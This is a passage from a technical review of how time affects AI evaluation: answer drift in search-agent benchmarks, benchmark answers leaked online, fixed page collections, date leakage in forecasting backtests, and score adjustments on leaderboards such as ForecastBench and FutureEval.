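*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured much faster changes. Its 77 tasks include finding a bag for a full day's backpacking for under $75. Many bags could qualify, so the benchmark has no fixed answers. GPT-5.4 judges answers by checking the agent's claims against the web pages the agent cites, as they appear at the time of judging.

The researchers saved one set of agents' outputs and judged it three times. The average score was 68.98% at first, 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30 days. Repeated judging of another fixed run gave totals within a point of each other, so chance variation in the judge is unlikely to explain the fall. Some claims probably lost their support because prices or availability had changed, and others may have become impossible to check because a page no longer opened.

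They also ran three agents twice, 30 days apart, and judged the outputs promptly both times. The scores did not fall systematically, and the agents ranked in the same order. Three agents give only three pairs to compare, so this is limited evidence that rankings are stable. On individual tasks, 43 of 342 pairwise orderings changed.

A delay in judging can therefore look like a difference in ability. If an evaluator judged one agent's outputs immediately and those of an equally good agent after 20 days, the second could appear about six points worse. Judging both on the same day does not prevent this if one agent searched weeks earlier.

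The results of the three studies differ because they kept different things fixed:

| Comparison | Kept the same | Updated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Questions and model answers | Correct answers | Some up-to-date answers had counted as wrong |
| Kuissi and colleagues | Questions and key facts | Documents and relevance judgments | All but one fact still had support |
| Huang and colleagues, saved outputs | Agents' outputs | Cited pages | Average score fell by 7.6 points in 30 days |
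| Huang and colleagues, new runs | Tasks and success criteria | Agents' outputs and cited pages | No systematic decline |

A score drifts when something fixed, such as an answer key or an agent's report, goes out of date. In the new EverydayBench runs, the agents and the judge saw the web at about the same time, so reporting a new price did not count against an agent. Drift also depends on the kind of fact, since shops can change their prices from one day to the next, while the general method behind a piece of code may remain useful after the code moves.

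### Old pages in search results

A new run gives up-to-date answers only if the search finds current pages or the model can tell which ones are old. *DR³-Eval* (Xie, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) has 100 research tasks, each with its own collection of stored web pages. The pages came from web searches with keywords chosen to lead to the right evidence, but the same searches also returned outdated, one-sided and inaccurate pages.

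All the models did better on a sample of 20 tasks when the researchers removed these misleading pages. The researchers removed all three kinds together, so the experiment does not show how much harm came from age alone.

BoolQ shows the effect of old text more clearly because each question has a supporting passage from when the benchmark was made. Jiang and colleagues asked the time-sensitive questions with and without these passages. Adding them lowered the temporal alignment gap for seven of the eight models; for GPT-4o-mini, it fell from +4.4 to −14.9. The researchers see this as evidence that outdated text can override a model's newer knowledge.

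But BoolQ began as a reading test, where the right answer is the one the passage supports, so a model that follows an old passage is answering correctly. The same behavior would be a problem in a search agent, which could give the user an old figure even if its model had learned the new one.

Neither experiment measures whether search engines rank newer pages higher. An evaluator could test this by giving a ranking system the same passages with different publication dates. Any change in order would be due to the dates. A preference for newer pages would help with questions about the present but could hurt on questions about an earlier year. In a test with both kinds of question, the share of each could therefore change how a search system ranks against others.

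### Benchmark answers online

Fixed questions create a further problem for search agents. The longer a benchmark is public, the more chances people have to copy it to other websites, and an agent may then find the answer to a test question instead of working it out. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguish three types of this contamination:

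- **Benchmark metadata leakage:** the search results include links to a benchmark or to a site that hosts test questions.
- **Question-context leakage:** the agent opens a page that contains the question's wording or very specific context, but not the answer.
- **Explicit answer leakage:** the agent opens a page that contains both the question and its answer.

Researchers ran Tongyi DeepResearch, an open search agent, on six sets of medical and scientific questions and used another model to detect explicit answers in the pages the agent opened.

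| Question set | Questions | Questions with a leaked answer | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (2020) | 1,273 | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| MMLU, medical (2021) | 544 | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| MedMCQA (2022) | 2,089 | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MedXpertQA (2025) | 2,450 | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology and chemistry (2025) | 149 | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
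| Medbullets (2025) | 298 | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |

Search raised the score on every set. A leaked answer can turn at most one wrong answer into a right one, so leaks can raise the score by no more than the share of questions that have them. On MedXpertQA, search added about 12 points, and the detected leaks can account for less than one of them. On MedMCQA, almost a quarter of the questions had leaked answers, so this limit does not rule out that leaks produced the entire 15-point gain.

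On MedMCQA, the agent correctly answered about 95% of the questions with leaked answers and about 85% of the others. If it would have done equally well on both groups without the leaks, they added roughly 2.5 points to its overall score. The real effect could be larger, since an agent tends to search longer on hard questions and so has more chances to come across their answers.

Wang and colleagues report score inflation of up to 4% on the Humanity's Last Exam questions. The figure appears to come from comparing the agent's score of 24.8% on all 149 questions with its 20.8% on those that had no metadata leakage. But these are different sets of questions, and one may be harder. Only three questions had a leaked answer, so explicit answers could have raised the overall score by at most two percentage points.

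The weaker types of leakage did not consistently raise accuracy. Agents answered questions with metadata leakage more accurately than the rest on four sets and less accurately on two. A link to a benchmark in the search results is therefore poor evidence that an agent cheated or even gained from the link.

Frequent leakage also does not always inflate a score by much. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. Its accuracy was 99% with search and 97% without, so leakage had little room to raise the score. The same rate of leakage on a harder test could have had a much greater effect.

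Restricting an agent to selected sources helps avoid leaked answers only if the test questions come from other sources. Valyu, an agent with its own search service, opened no leaked answers on the 100 MedQA questions. When Wang and colleagues tried questions based on PubMed, a database of medical papers that Valyu can search, they found contamination in most of them. The paper gives the rate as 65% in one place and 78% in another.

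If copies of a benchmark accumulate online, a newer agent could score higher than an older one without being better at research. The study did not measure this effect because it did not repeat its tests over time. A benchmark's age alone is a poor guide to exposure, since MedMCQA had far more leaked answers than the older MedQA. Rerunning the same agent on the same questions after a year would measure the effect better.

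### Why BrowseComp-Plus has fewer questions

A fixed collection of stored pages can prevent several of these problems. The pages do not change, every model searches the same material, and nobody can add new copies of the answer key. Forecasting tests also use such collections to hide later events from models.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, built such a collection for BrowseComp. It contains 100,195 documents but covers only 830 of the original 1,266 questions. The researchers lost the other 436 at three stages:

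| Stage | Questions lost | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 looked for supporting pages | 124 | 1,142 |
| A program downloaded the pages | 137 | 1,005 |
| People checked the evidence | 175 | 830 |

BrowseComp supplies questions and answers but no links to supporting pages. The researchers therefore gave o3 each question with its correct answer and asked it to find evidence. o3 supplied none for 124 questions, either because its output had the wrong format or it was not confident enough.

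For another 137 questions, the program could not download at least one of the pages that o3 had cited, which the paper attributes to invented web addresses and download problems. The researchers dropped these questions because one missing page could leave a clue without support.

Student annotators then checked the remaining evidence. If a clue lacked support, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. Insufficient evidence was the most common reason for dropping a question at this stage. The researchers also excluded 42 questions that required distances from Google Maps and 13 that had an ambiguous answer or several valid ones. Some other questions were faulty, including one whose clues treated two people with the same name as one person.

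The paper does not attribute the missing questions to link rot, the gradual disappearance of web pages. There was no original list of links to check, and an address that o3 invented never led to a page. Some of the original pages may have disappeared before the annotators searched for them, but the paper's figures do not show how many.

The losses also changed the source mix. Questions were more likely to be kept if o3 could find evidence for them and a program could download it. The remaining set may therefore suit OpenAI's models better than the original did, although o3 knew the answers when it searched. Testing agents from several companies with live search on both the retained and excluded questions would show whether the selection favoured any of them.

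### Changing the search tool

Because the pages were fixed, Chen and colleagues could change the search tool without changing anything else. They compared BM25, an older method that matches words, with Qwen3-Embed-8B, which compares the meaning of texts.

| Accuracy (%) | BM25 | Qwen3-Embed-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 28.7 | 42.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0 | 28.7 |
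| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 | 36.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5 | 33.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3 | 36.8 |

The better search tool helped every model, but not equally. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from fourth place to last, while Claude Sonnet 4 rose from last to fourth. The top three stayed in the same order. A fixed collection therefore rules out the pages as the cause of a difference, but the ranking still depends on how the models search them.

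The collection nearly always contains enough evidence to answer the questions. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of them correctly when it was given all the supporting documents, and human reviewers confirmed that the documents for the remaining questions also contained the necessary evidence. The low scores in the table therefore come mostly from failing to find or use the evidence rather than from missing pages.

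### What a fixed collection leaves out

The live web contains far more pages, including many that look useful but aren't. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of size by expanding the collection to about 9.8 million documents, nearly 100 times the original number. Qwen3-32B's accuracy with the better search tool fell from 10.4% to 7.1%. With BM25, it rose from 3.5% to 5.4%, perhaps because more text lets BM25 estimate more accurately how distinctive a word is.

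They conclude that the smaller collection gives the same overall picture, but they tested the larger one only with Qwen3-32B and Search-R1, both weak models. A model that scores 70% on the smaller collection might lose more points than these two did, or it might be better at ignoring the additional pages.

In DR³-Eval, Xie and colleagues gave agents private files and stored web pages and asked them to write a report. When the stored text for each task grew from 64,000 to 512,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4's overall score fell from 70.7 to 65.6, but all eight models kept the same order. However, every collection contained the pages needed for the task, whereas a user on the live web can't be sure that such pages exist.

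The researchers also compared stored pages with live search directly, using two models and some of the English tasks:

| Score | Qwen3-235B, stored | Qwen3-235B, live | Gemini 2.5 Pro, stored | Gemini 2.5 Pro, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key points from web pages | 33.2 | 38.5 | 40.4 | 41.9 |
| Key points from the user's files | 23.9 | 20.2 | 27.4 | 25.4 |
| Required sources cited | 36.3 | 28.0 | 50.4 | 49.0 |
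| Claims supported by their source | 59.0 | 60.3 | 76.3 | 75.9 |
| Instructions followed | 73.6 | 79.2 | 80.1 | 84.1 |
| Depth of analysis | 63.8 | 62.0 | 67.8 | 70.4 |
| Overall | 48.3 | 48.0 | 57.1 | 57.8 |

The overall scores differ by less than a point, and Xie and colleagues conclude that stored pages can reliably replace live search. For Qwen, though, the totals are similar only because changes of up to 8.3 points cancel out. Xie and colleagues also describe the citation results as particularly consistent, which is true for Gemini but not for Qwen.

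Qwen's research on the live web may have been just as good despite its lower citation score. The score counts only sources on a list that the researchers drew up in advance, but the live web may contain other pages with the same information. With live search, Qwen covered more of the expected key points from the web. A human check of the unlisted sources would show whether they were as good as the listed ones.

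Other benchmarks show larger differences between live and stored pages. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran models on search tasks with both and found that results depended substantially on which evidence was available and how it was presented. They caution that the comparison does not isolate the effect of changes on the web. A stored copy may also present a page differently from a live search tool, so a model can do better or worse even if the facts are the same.

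Like a shared search tool, a stored collection is therefore better for comparing models than for testing finished products. The collection also needs a date, since a gold answer that was right when the researchers stored the pages may be wrong today. If each question specifies that date, its gold answer can stay the same. To keep a test current, its maintainers could store a new set of pages each year, recheck the answers, and run the older models on both sets to measure how much the update itself changes the scores.

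## Forecasting questions and models with different cutoffs

In a forecasting test, a model estimates how likely a future event is, such as a ceasefire before a certain date. Nobody can grade the answer until the event happens or the deadline passes, which may take months. Many researchers avoid the wait through backtesting, also called retrospective forecasting, in which they ask about the recent past and give the model only information that was available at an earlier date. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), which introduced the test ForecastBench, gives the example of forecasting whether a nuclear detonation would occur in 2023, which a model can still do if its cutoff is before the end of that year.

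A backtest measures forecasting only if the model has no access to the outcome. Date leakage occurs when information from after the supposed forecast date reaches the model, whether through its training data, search results or the way researchers choose the questions.

### The Brier score

Most of these tests use the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

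Here p is the forecast probability, y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of questions. Suppose a model gives 80% to an event that happens, and 30% and 90% to two events that don't. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.81, so the Brier score is 0.31. Lower is better, and the model did worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time, because it gave 90% to an event that didn't happen.

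Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% worsens it to 0.25.

Some leaderboards convert the Brier score to the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), on which higher is better and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50. The index is not the percentage of correct answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* gives the example of a forecaster who assigns 51% to every event that happens and 49% to every event that doesn't. Every forecast is on the correct side of 50%, but the forecaster's index is only 51.

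### Questions that give away the answer

A backtest needs questions whose answers are already known, and that requirement can reveal an answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) gives the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model told that it is taking a backtest in 2025 can infer that the answer is no, even if it does not know that she died.

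Paleka and colleagues found the same problem in published question sets. One set contains only questions that resolved by January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. A question with such a distant deadline can resolve that early only if the answer is yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in that set had resolved early, and in another set at least 10% were trivial for the same reason. They recommend keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been verified by the time of the test.

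Writing the questions from news articles after the events causes a different bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such set includes a question about whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would have asked that beforehand. Even weak classifiers reached more than 80% accuracy on the yes-or-no questions in this set.

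### Date filters on search engines

If the model can search, the researchers also have to hide later pages from it. They usually do this with the search engine's date filter. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) audited this method with 393 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. For each question, a language model wrote 10 to 20 queries, and the researchers fetched about 100 pages that Google's filter dated to before the question opened. They did the same with DuckDuckGo for 389 of the questions. The model gpt-oss-120b then rated every page from 0 (no relevant later information) to 4 (the answer itself).

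| Questions with at least one page that contained | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Major later information (rating 3 or 4) | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| The answer itself (rating 4) | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Each question has about 100 pages, and one bad page is enough for the question to count as affected. Only about a third of the pages contained anything from after the date, and an agent that opens five pages may well miss the one with the answer. The model's ratings seem reasonably sound. On 134 pages that people also rated, the model gave the same rating 76.1% of the time, with 0 and 1 counted as equal, and most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings.

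To measure the effect on scores, the researchers had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after the model's cutoff. Google had returned at least one page with the answer for each question.

| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.244 |
| No later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Major later information or the answer | 4.8 | 0.108 |
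| The answer only | 2.6 | 0.129 |

Leaked pages improved the score from 0.24 to 0.108 (the paper's abstract gives 0.10). The clean pages did not help, so a researcher unaware of the leaks would have credited the improvement to the model's use of search.

An ordinary backtest would probably show a smaller effect, because El Lahib and colleagues chose questions with leaked answers and gave the model only the pages that leaked them. If leaks improve the score by 0.134 on the 41% of questions with a leaked answer and change nothing on the rest, the average improvement is 0.055. That is still large on a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

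El Lahib and colleagues identify four ways later information gets past the filter. The simplest is that publishers update old pages. One question from November 2021 was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a missile database that was first published in 2017 but had since been updated to list launches up to 2023.

The page for an old article can also include newer material. For the same question, Google returned a 2016 article whose text was harmless, but a box of related stories on the page mentioned a launch in December 2023.

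Some web pages also show the wrong date. One was marked as last updated in 2020 but included the fact that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A program that checked the stated date of each search result would have let it through.

The last mechanism is the absence of an expected event. A CNN timeline of the conflict between the United States and Iran covered 1951 to 2025 and mentioned no war, which nearly reveals the answer to a question about whether the two countries would be at war by 2024.

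Leaks were more common for older questions, since publishers have had longer to change the pages. On Google, 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with 26.6% for 2025. A backtest on older questions may therefore overstate a search system's accuracy more than one on recent questions, even with the same system and filter.

### Search rankings that reflect later events

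Even if every page with later information were removed, the order of the search results could still reveal some of it. Google ranks pages from 2018 using its current software and current information about what matters. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with the results limited to before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology appeared prominently. The institute became widely known only after the COVID-19 pandemic began. A search for "jan 6" limited to before 2020 returned an article on how the Electoral College works, although the date became closely tied to US politics only through the events of January 6, 2021.

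These search results give a model a hint about which institutions and dates will become important. Paleka and colleagues can't prove that later events caused the rankings, because nobody can run the 2018 version of the search engine for comparison.

Using another model to remove suspicious pages does not help with the ranking and can introduce its own bias. A removed page may have pointed towards the wrong outcome before it was updated. A forecaster at the time would have read it and might have been misled, but the model in the backtest never sees it and so looks better than it would have been. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking pages with a simple word-matching method or a model trained before the forecast date, though either may find pages that are less useful.

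### Stored pages from before the forecast date

Snapshots, the stored page collections that give search agents the same material, can also keep later edits out of a backtest.

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a set of long engineering tasks, lets agents search a snapshot from October 1, 2026. The researchers checked how well the snapshot service hides later material. The service returned none of 1,100 items created after their cutoff dates. Four of 600 search sessions for research papers and software libraries returned content that was too new or that the researchers could not date.

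They also had a model forecast 150 resolved questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. With the snapshot, the model did as well as the market price at each question's cutoff. With only a publication-date filter, which can let later content through, the model's Brier score was 0.052 better than the market's. Forecasters rarely beat market prices by a wide margin, so a large lead in a backtest suggests leakage. Matching the market is weaker evidence of a clean test, since a small leak could raise a poor forecaster to the same score.

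The snapshot's search rankings still slightly favoured papers and software packages that became prominent after the cutoff, about as much as live search does.

Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, built a searchable archive for FABench, a test of 287 questions with a forecast date of July 1, 2026. The archive contains about 20.1 million news pages that Common Crawl captured before that date, and 684 Wikipedia articles, each in its last version before that date. The search matches words and uses only the archived text to calculate how distinctive each word is, so later events cannot affect the order of results.

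Agents can also search the live web for pages that the archive lacks. Another language model reads each page first and withholds it if it contains later information or if its timing is unclear. This model is given neither the question nor the answer. The filter in an earlier system, Agentic Time Machine, was given the answer, and it withheld a legitimate forecast of award nominations, published two days before the announcement, because the forecast matched the outcome.

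In the runs with screened web search alone, the reviewer withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages for containing later information. Wang and colleagues repeated the review of 3,087 pages with more reasoning and found 14 that had passed but contained later information. The same model did both reviews, so the second review would miss leaks that the model tends to overlook.

Searching both the archive and the screened web raised the Brier Index of the eight models by 3.4 points on average. The archive alone, whose pages can't contain later information, gave about four fifths of that gain. In the date-filter audit, by contrast, clean pages did not help. The models in FABench are newer and chose their own searches, whereas gpt-oss-120b in the audit received dozens of pages that another process had selected.

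Every model scored 0.3 to 1.5 points higher with screened web search alone than with the archive alone. The web may have supplied useful pages that the archive lacked, but Google still returned results in their present order, so the ranking may also have leaked some later information. Wang and colleagues take the small difference as a sign that little later information got through.

Hiding later pages does not give all the models the same starting knowledge. Only three of the eight had training cutoffs stated by their developers:

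| Brier Index | Stated cutoff | No search | Archive only | Archive and screened web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 58.4 |
| GPT-6 Sol | April 2026 | 53.5 | 56.5 | 57.6 |

Opus was the best of the eight models without search but came fourth with the archive and the web. Opus may have had better background from two more months of news, until search supplied the same news to the other models. It also read less than one page per question, so it got less from search than they did. The differences are small for 287 questions and could be partly due to chance.

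FABench also does not remove the bias that comes from choosing questions after the fact, because agents that could see the outcomes wrote some of its questions.

### A jump at each model's own cutoff

Even without search, a question set that tests forecasting in one model can partly test memory in a model with a later cutoff. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments between 2023 and 2025. The models' stated cutoffs ranged from April 2024 to January 2025.

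The researchers plotted the Brier scores of two models by quarter. GPT-5.1's score jumped by about 0.13 at its stated cutoff of September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's jumped by about 0.17 at its own cutoff of January 2025. If the later questions had simply been harder, both models should have got worse at the same time.

Human forecasts support this. Metaculus users had a Brier score of 0.232 on questions that resolved before the models' cutoffs and 0.243 on those that resolved afterwards, counting only forecasts from the first two weeks of each question, when nobody could know the outcome. The models averaged 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones. They were therefore about as accurate as people when they had to forecast, and far more accurate when they could have learned the answers.

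The last quarter of 2024 falls after GPT-5.1's cutoff and before DeepSeek's:

| Brier score | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from October to December 2024 | 0.204 | 0.136 |
| Questions after both cutoffs | 0.21 | 0.23 |

GPT-5.1 is slightly better (by 0.02) on the questions that are forecasts for both models, but DeepSeek is much better (by 0.068) on those from the last quarter of 2024. On a test that mixes the two kinds, DeepSeek gets the better overall score if more than about 23% of the questions come from that quarter. If half did, DeepSeek would score 0.183 and GPT-5.1 0.207, where lower is better, and DeepSeek would appear to be the better forecaster.

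DeepSeek's score of 0.136 is well short of perfect, so the model had not memorized all the answers, perhaps because its effective cutoff for the relevant news was earlier than the stated one. The paper gives DeepSeek's cutoff as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in others.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The comparison for the last quarter of 2024 has no confidence interval or question count. The paper also counts a question about whether Israel and Lebanon would reach a ceasefire by January 1, 2025 as later than every model's cutoff. But the ceasefire happened before that deadline, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the nine models, has a January 2025 cutoff. Mistakes like this would tend to make the gap between the periods look smaller, because some models could already know the answers to questions counted as forecasts.

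A fair comparison therefore needs questions that resolve after every model's cutoff, with a margin in case a model's training data extends past its stated cutoff. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o has a stated cutoff of October 2023, and it normally answered that it didn't know when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. This may have been a guess, since a visit that month was already under discussion in October. Paleka and colleagues consider it safe to use questions that resolve after a model's release date, provided that the developer doesn't later add news to the model's system prompt.

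### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Researchers could use far more past questions if a model could ignore what it learned after a given date. Li and colleagues told the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023, which was before any test question resolved. This closed 48% of the gap between questions from before and after the cutoffs. Adding step-by-step reasoning to this instruction changed little.

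Under the instruction, 98.8% of the reasoning texts from models specially trained to reason contained no explicit reference to later events. Those models still had a larger gap than the others, 0.097 compared with 0.067. Checking whether a model mentions later events is therefore a poor test of whether it uses its knowledge of them.

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) helps explain why the instruction to assume an earlier cutoff works only partly. Three models gave the older answer to about 82.5% of direct questions about facts that had changed, such as who the US president is, but succeeded on only 19.2% of questions about indirect consequences. For example, a model told to assume a 2018 cutoff should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it should know nothing of the pandemic that delayed them to 2021.

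In that study, reasoning models did much better on the indirect questions, and DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 70% of them. This result seems to conflict with the larger gaps that Li and colleagues found, but the two tests measure different things. In the Olympics test, a model chooses between two answers and can work out which one the examiner wants. A probability forecast has no equally obvious answer to aim for, so knowledge of the outcome can shift the forecast without appearing in the reasoning.

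How much a model benefits from knowledge it was told to suppress also depends on the topic. With the instruction, Li and colleagues still found a gap of 0.111 on politics and geopolitics but only 0.010 on business. They suggest that elections and wars are harder to set aside because they are heavily covered. A question set full of elections would then give a model with a later cutoff a bigger unfair advantage than a set about company results.

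### ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment

Asking only about events that have not happened yet keeps the answers out of the training data and the search results. But a model released in autumn then answers different questions from one released in spring, and one set of questions may be harder.

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench has this problem because it regularly issues new questions. Epoch AI describes a design in which half the questions are "market" questions from sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and half are "dataset" questions that a program writes from databases of economic figures, conflicts and share prices.

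At first, ForecastBench ranked forecasters by ordinary Brier scores. That works if everyone answers the same questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, but not if the sets differ. The institute therefore estimates how hard each question is and corrects for it. For dataset questions it uses a two-way fixed effects model, which in its standard form is

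Brier score of forecaster i on question j = aᵢ + gⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ is the forecaster's level of error, gⱼ is the difficulty of the question, and eᵢⱼ is what the other two terms leave unexplained. The method finds the values of a and g that best fit all the scores. A forecaster's adjusted score is the average, over the questions it answered, of its Brier score minus the question's difficulty. For market questions, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price.

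Suppose model A takes the test in spring and model B in autumn, and a reference forecaster takes both:

| Brier score (lower is better) | Model A, spring | Model B, autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Reference forecaster | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Difference | +0.02 | +0.01 |

A has the better raw score, but the reference forecaster also found the autumn questions harder. Compared with that forecaster, B did better.

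The institute tested the method on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum post based on ForecastBench's code and data, reports that the adjusted ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores.

### When the adjustment fails

The example works only if the reference forecaster was equally good in both seasons. An old model used as the reference would know less about current events in autumn than in spring. Suppose this alone added 0.03 to its autumn score. Without that increase, the reference would have scored 0.12, B's difference would be +0.04, and A would have done better than B. ForecastBench limits the problem by leaving models out of the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff, although a model's forecasts may get worse well before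 that.

At least one forecaster must also have answered questions in both spring and autumn, because otherwise the equation cannot separate harder questions from weaker forecasters. For market questions, the market price serves as that forecaster, provided that the market prices both sets about equally well.

The adjustment also assumes that a harder question adds the same amount to everyone's score. Dominus found that, across 423,396 forecasts for market questions, the average forecaster's squared error rose by only about 0.67 for each 1-unit rise in the market's. If that ratio also held between the two seasons in the example, A would have scored about 0.12 + 0.67 × 0.05 = 0.153 on the autumn questions. That is better than B's 0.16, so the adjustment would have put the wrong model first. The assumption is closer to true for the best forecasters, because their results relative to the market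 depend less on how uncertain the market is.

These assumptions matter most for the comparison with people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, compares models with superforecasters, who are people with outstanding forecasting records. But the superforecasters answered only once, in July 2024. Good Judgment objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the models are "being scored on entirely different questions", so the comparison is partly an extrapolation. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services. The Forecasting Research Institute has announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

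The published index can also change for a forecaster who does nothing. On the 57 market questions that have resolved, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, which gives an adjusted score of −0.0173. ForecastBench converts this to an index with

index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C))

where C is the average difficulty of all market questions so far. From April to August 2026, C rose from about 0.056 to 0.077, and the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 although their forecasts and adjusted score stayed the same. Everyone on the board on a given day has the same C, so the order is unaffected. But comparing one model's index from April with another's from August would be a mistake, and the adjusted scores are the ones to use.

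### Market prices in the prompt

ForecastBench's main competition gives models the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. Dominus calculates that submitting this price unchanged would give an index of 70.93 on market questions. Of 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher.

The institute also runs its own simple models with and without the price. Their median index on market questions was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Comparing an old model that had no price with a new one that did would therefore mostly measure the benefit of having the price.

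Paleka and colleagues warn that in backtests, a model may find old market prices through search or have seen them in training, so its score can match the crowd's without any independent forecasting. Wang and colleagues therefore block 14 prediction-market websites in FABench. On the 54 questions that match a Polymarket bet, six of the eight models still scored within 3 points of the market price on the Brier Index.

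### Bots and professionals on the same questions

In Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments, bots and a team of professional forecasters answer the same questions, so their scores within a season can be compared without adjusting for difficulty. According to Metaculus, the spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions that resolved between January and May.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how a team of the best bots did against the professionals in each season. A score of 0 means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

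| Season | Bot team's score per question | Significant lead for the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer lead of 0.26 points has a p-value of 0.935, so equally good teams would very often differ by at least that much by chance. The change since spring is not significant either.

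Comparing seasons has the same problem, because each season uses different questions. Between the end of 2024 and the middle of 2025, the bots fell from 8.9 to 20.03 points behind, but language models probably did not become worse at forecasting in those months. The questions, the team members and chance can evidently change the result by about ten points. The later improvement of almost 19 points was larger and lasted for two seasons, so real progress by the bots is the more likely explanation.

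The professionals serve as the reference, much as the market price does in ForecastBench. If a season has many questions with nearly certain answers, both teams will give similar probabilities and the gap between them will shrink, even if neither team has changed. Publishing the gap separately for questions on which the professionals were confident and those on which they were unsure would show how much the mix of questions affects it.

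The result also depends on which bots are in the team. In summer, a team of the ten best bots practically tied with the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. When forecasters were ranked individually, the professionals took the first four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring.

A live tournament also allows a clean test of search tools, because no page contains the outcome yet. In spring, Metaculus entered eleven bots that all used DeepSeek-R1 but had different search set-ups. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the differences between their scores were small enough to be due to chance. In a backtest, the scores might have differed widely if some set-ups let through more pages published after the forecast date than others.

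Entering an old and a new release in the same season would compare them in the same way, though the newer model may still have an advantage from more recent background knowledge. Running both models with and without search would help show how much of the newer model's lead disappears when the older one has access to the same news.
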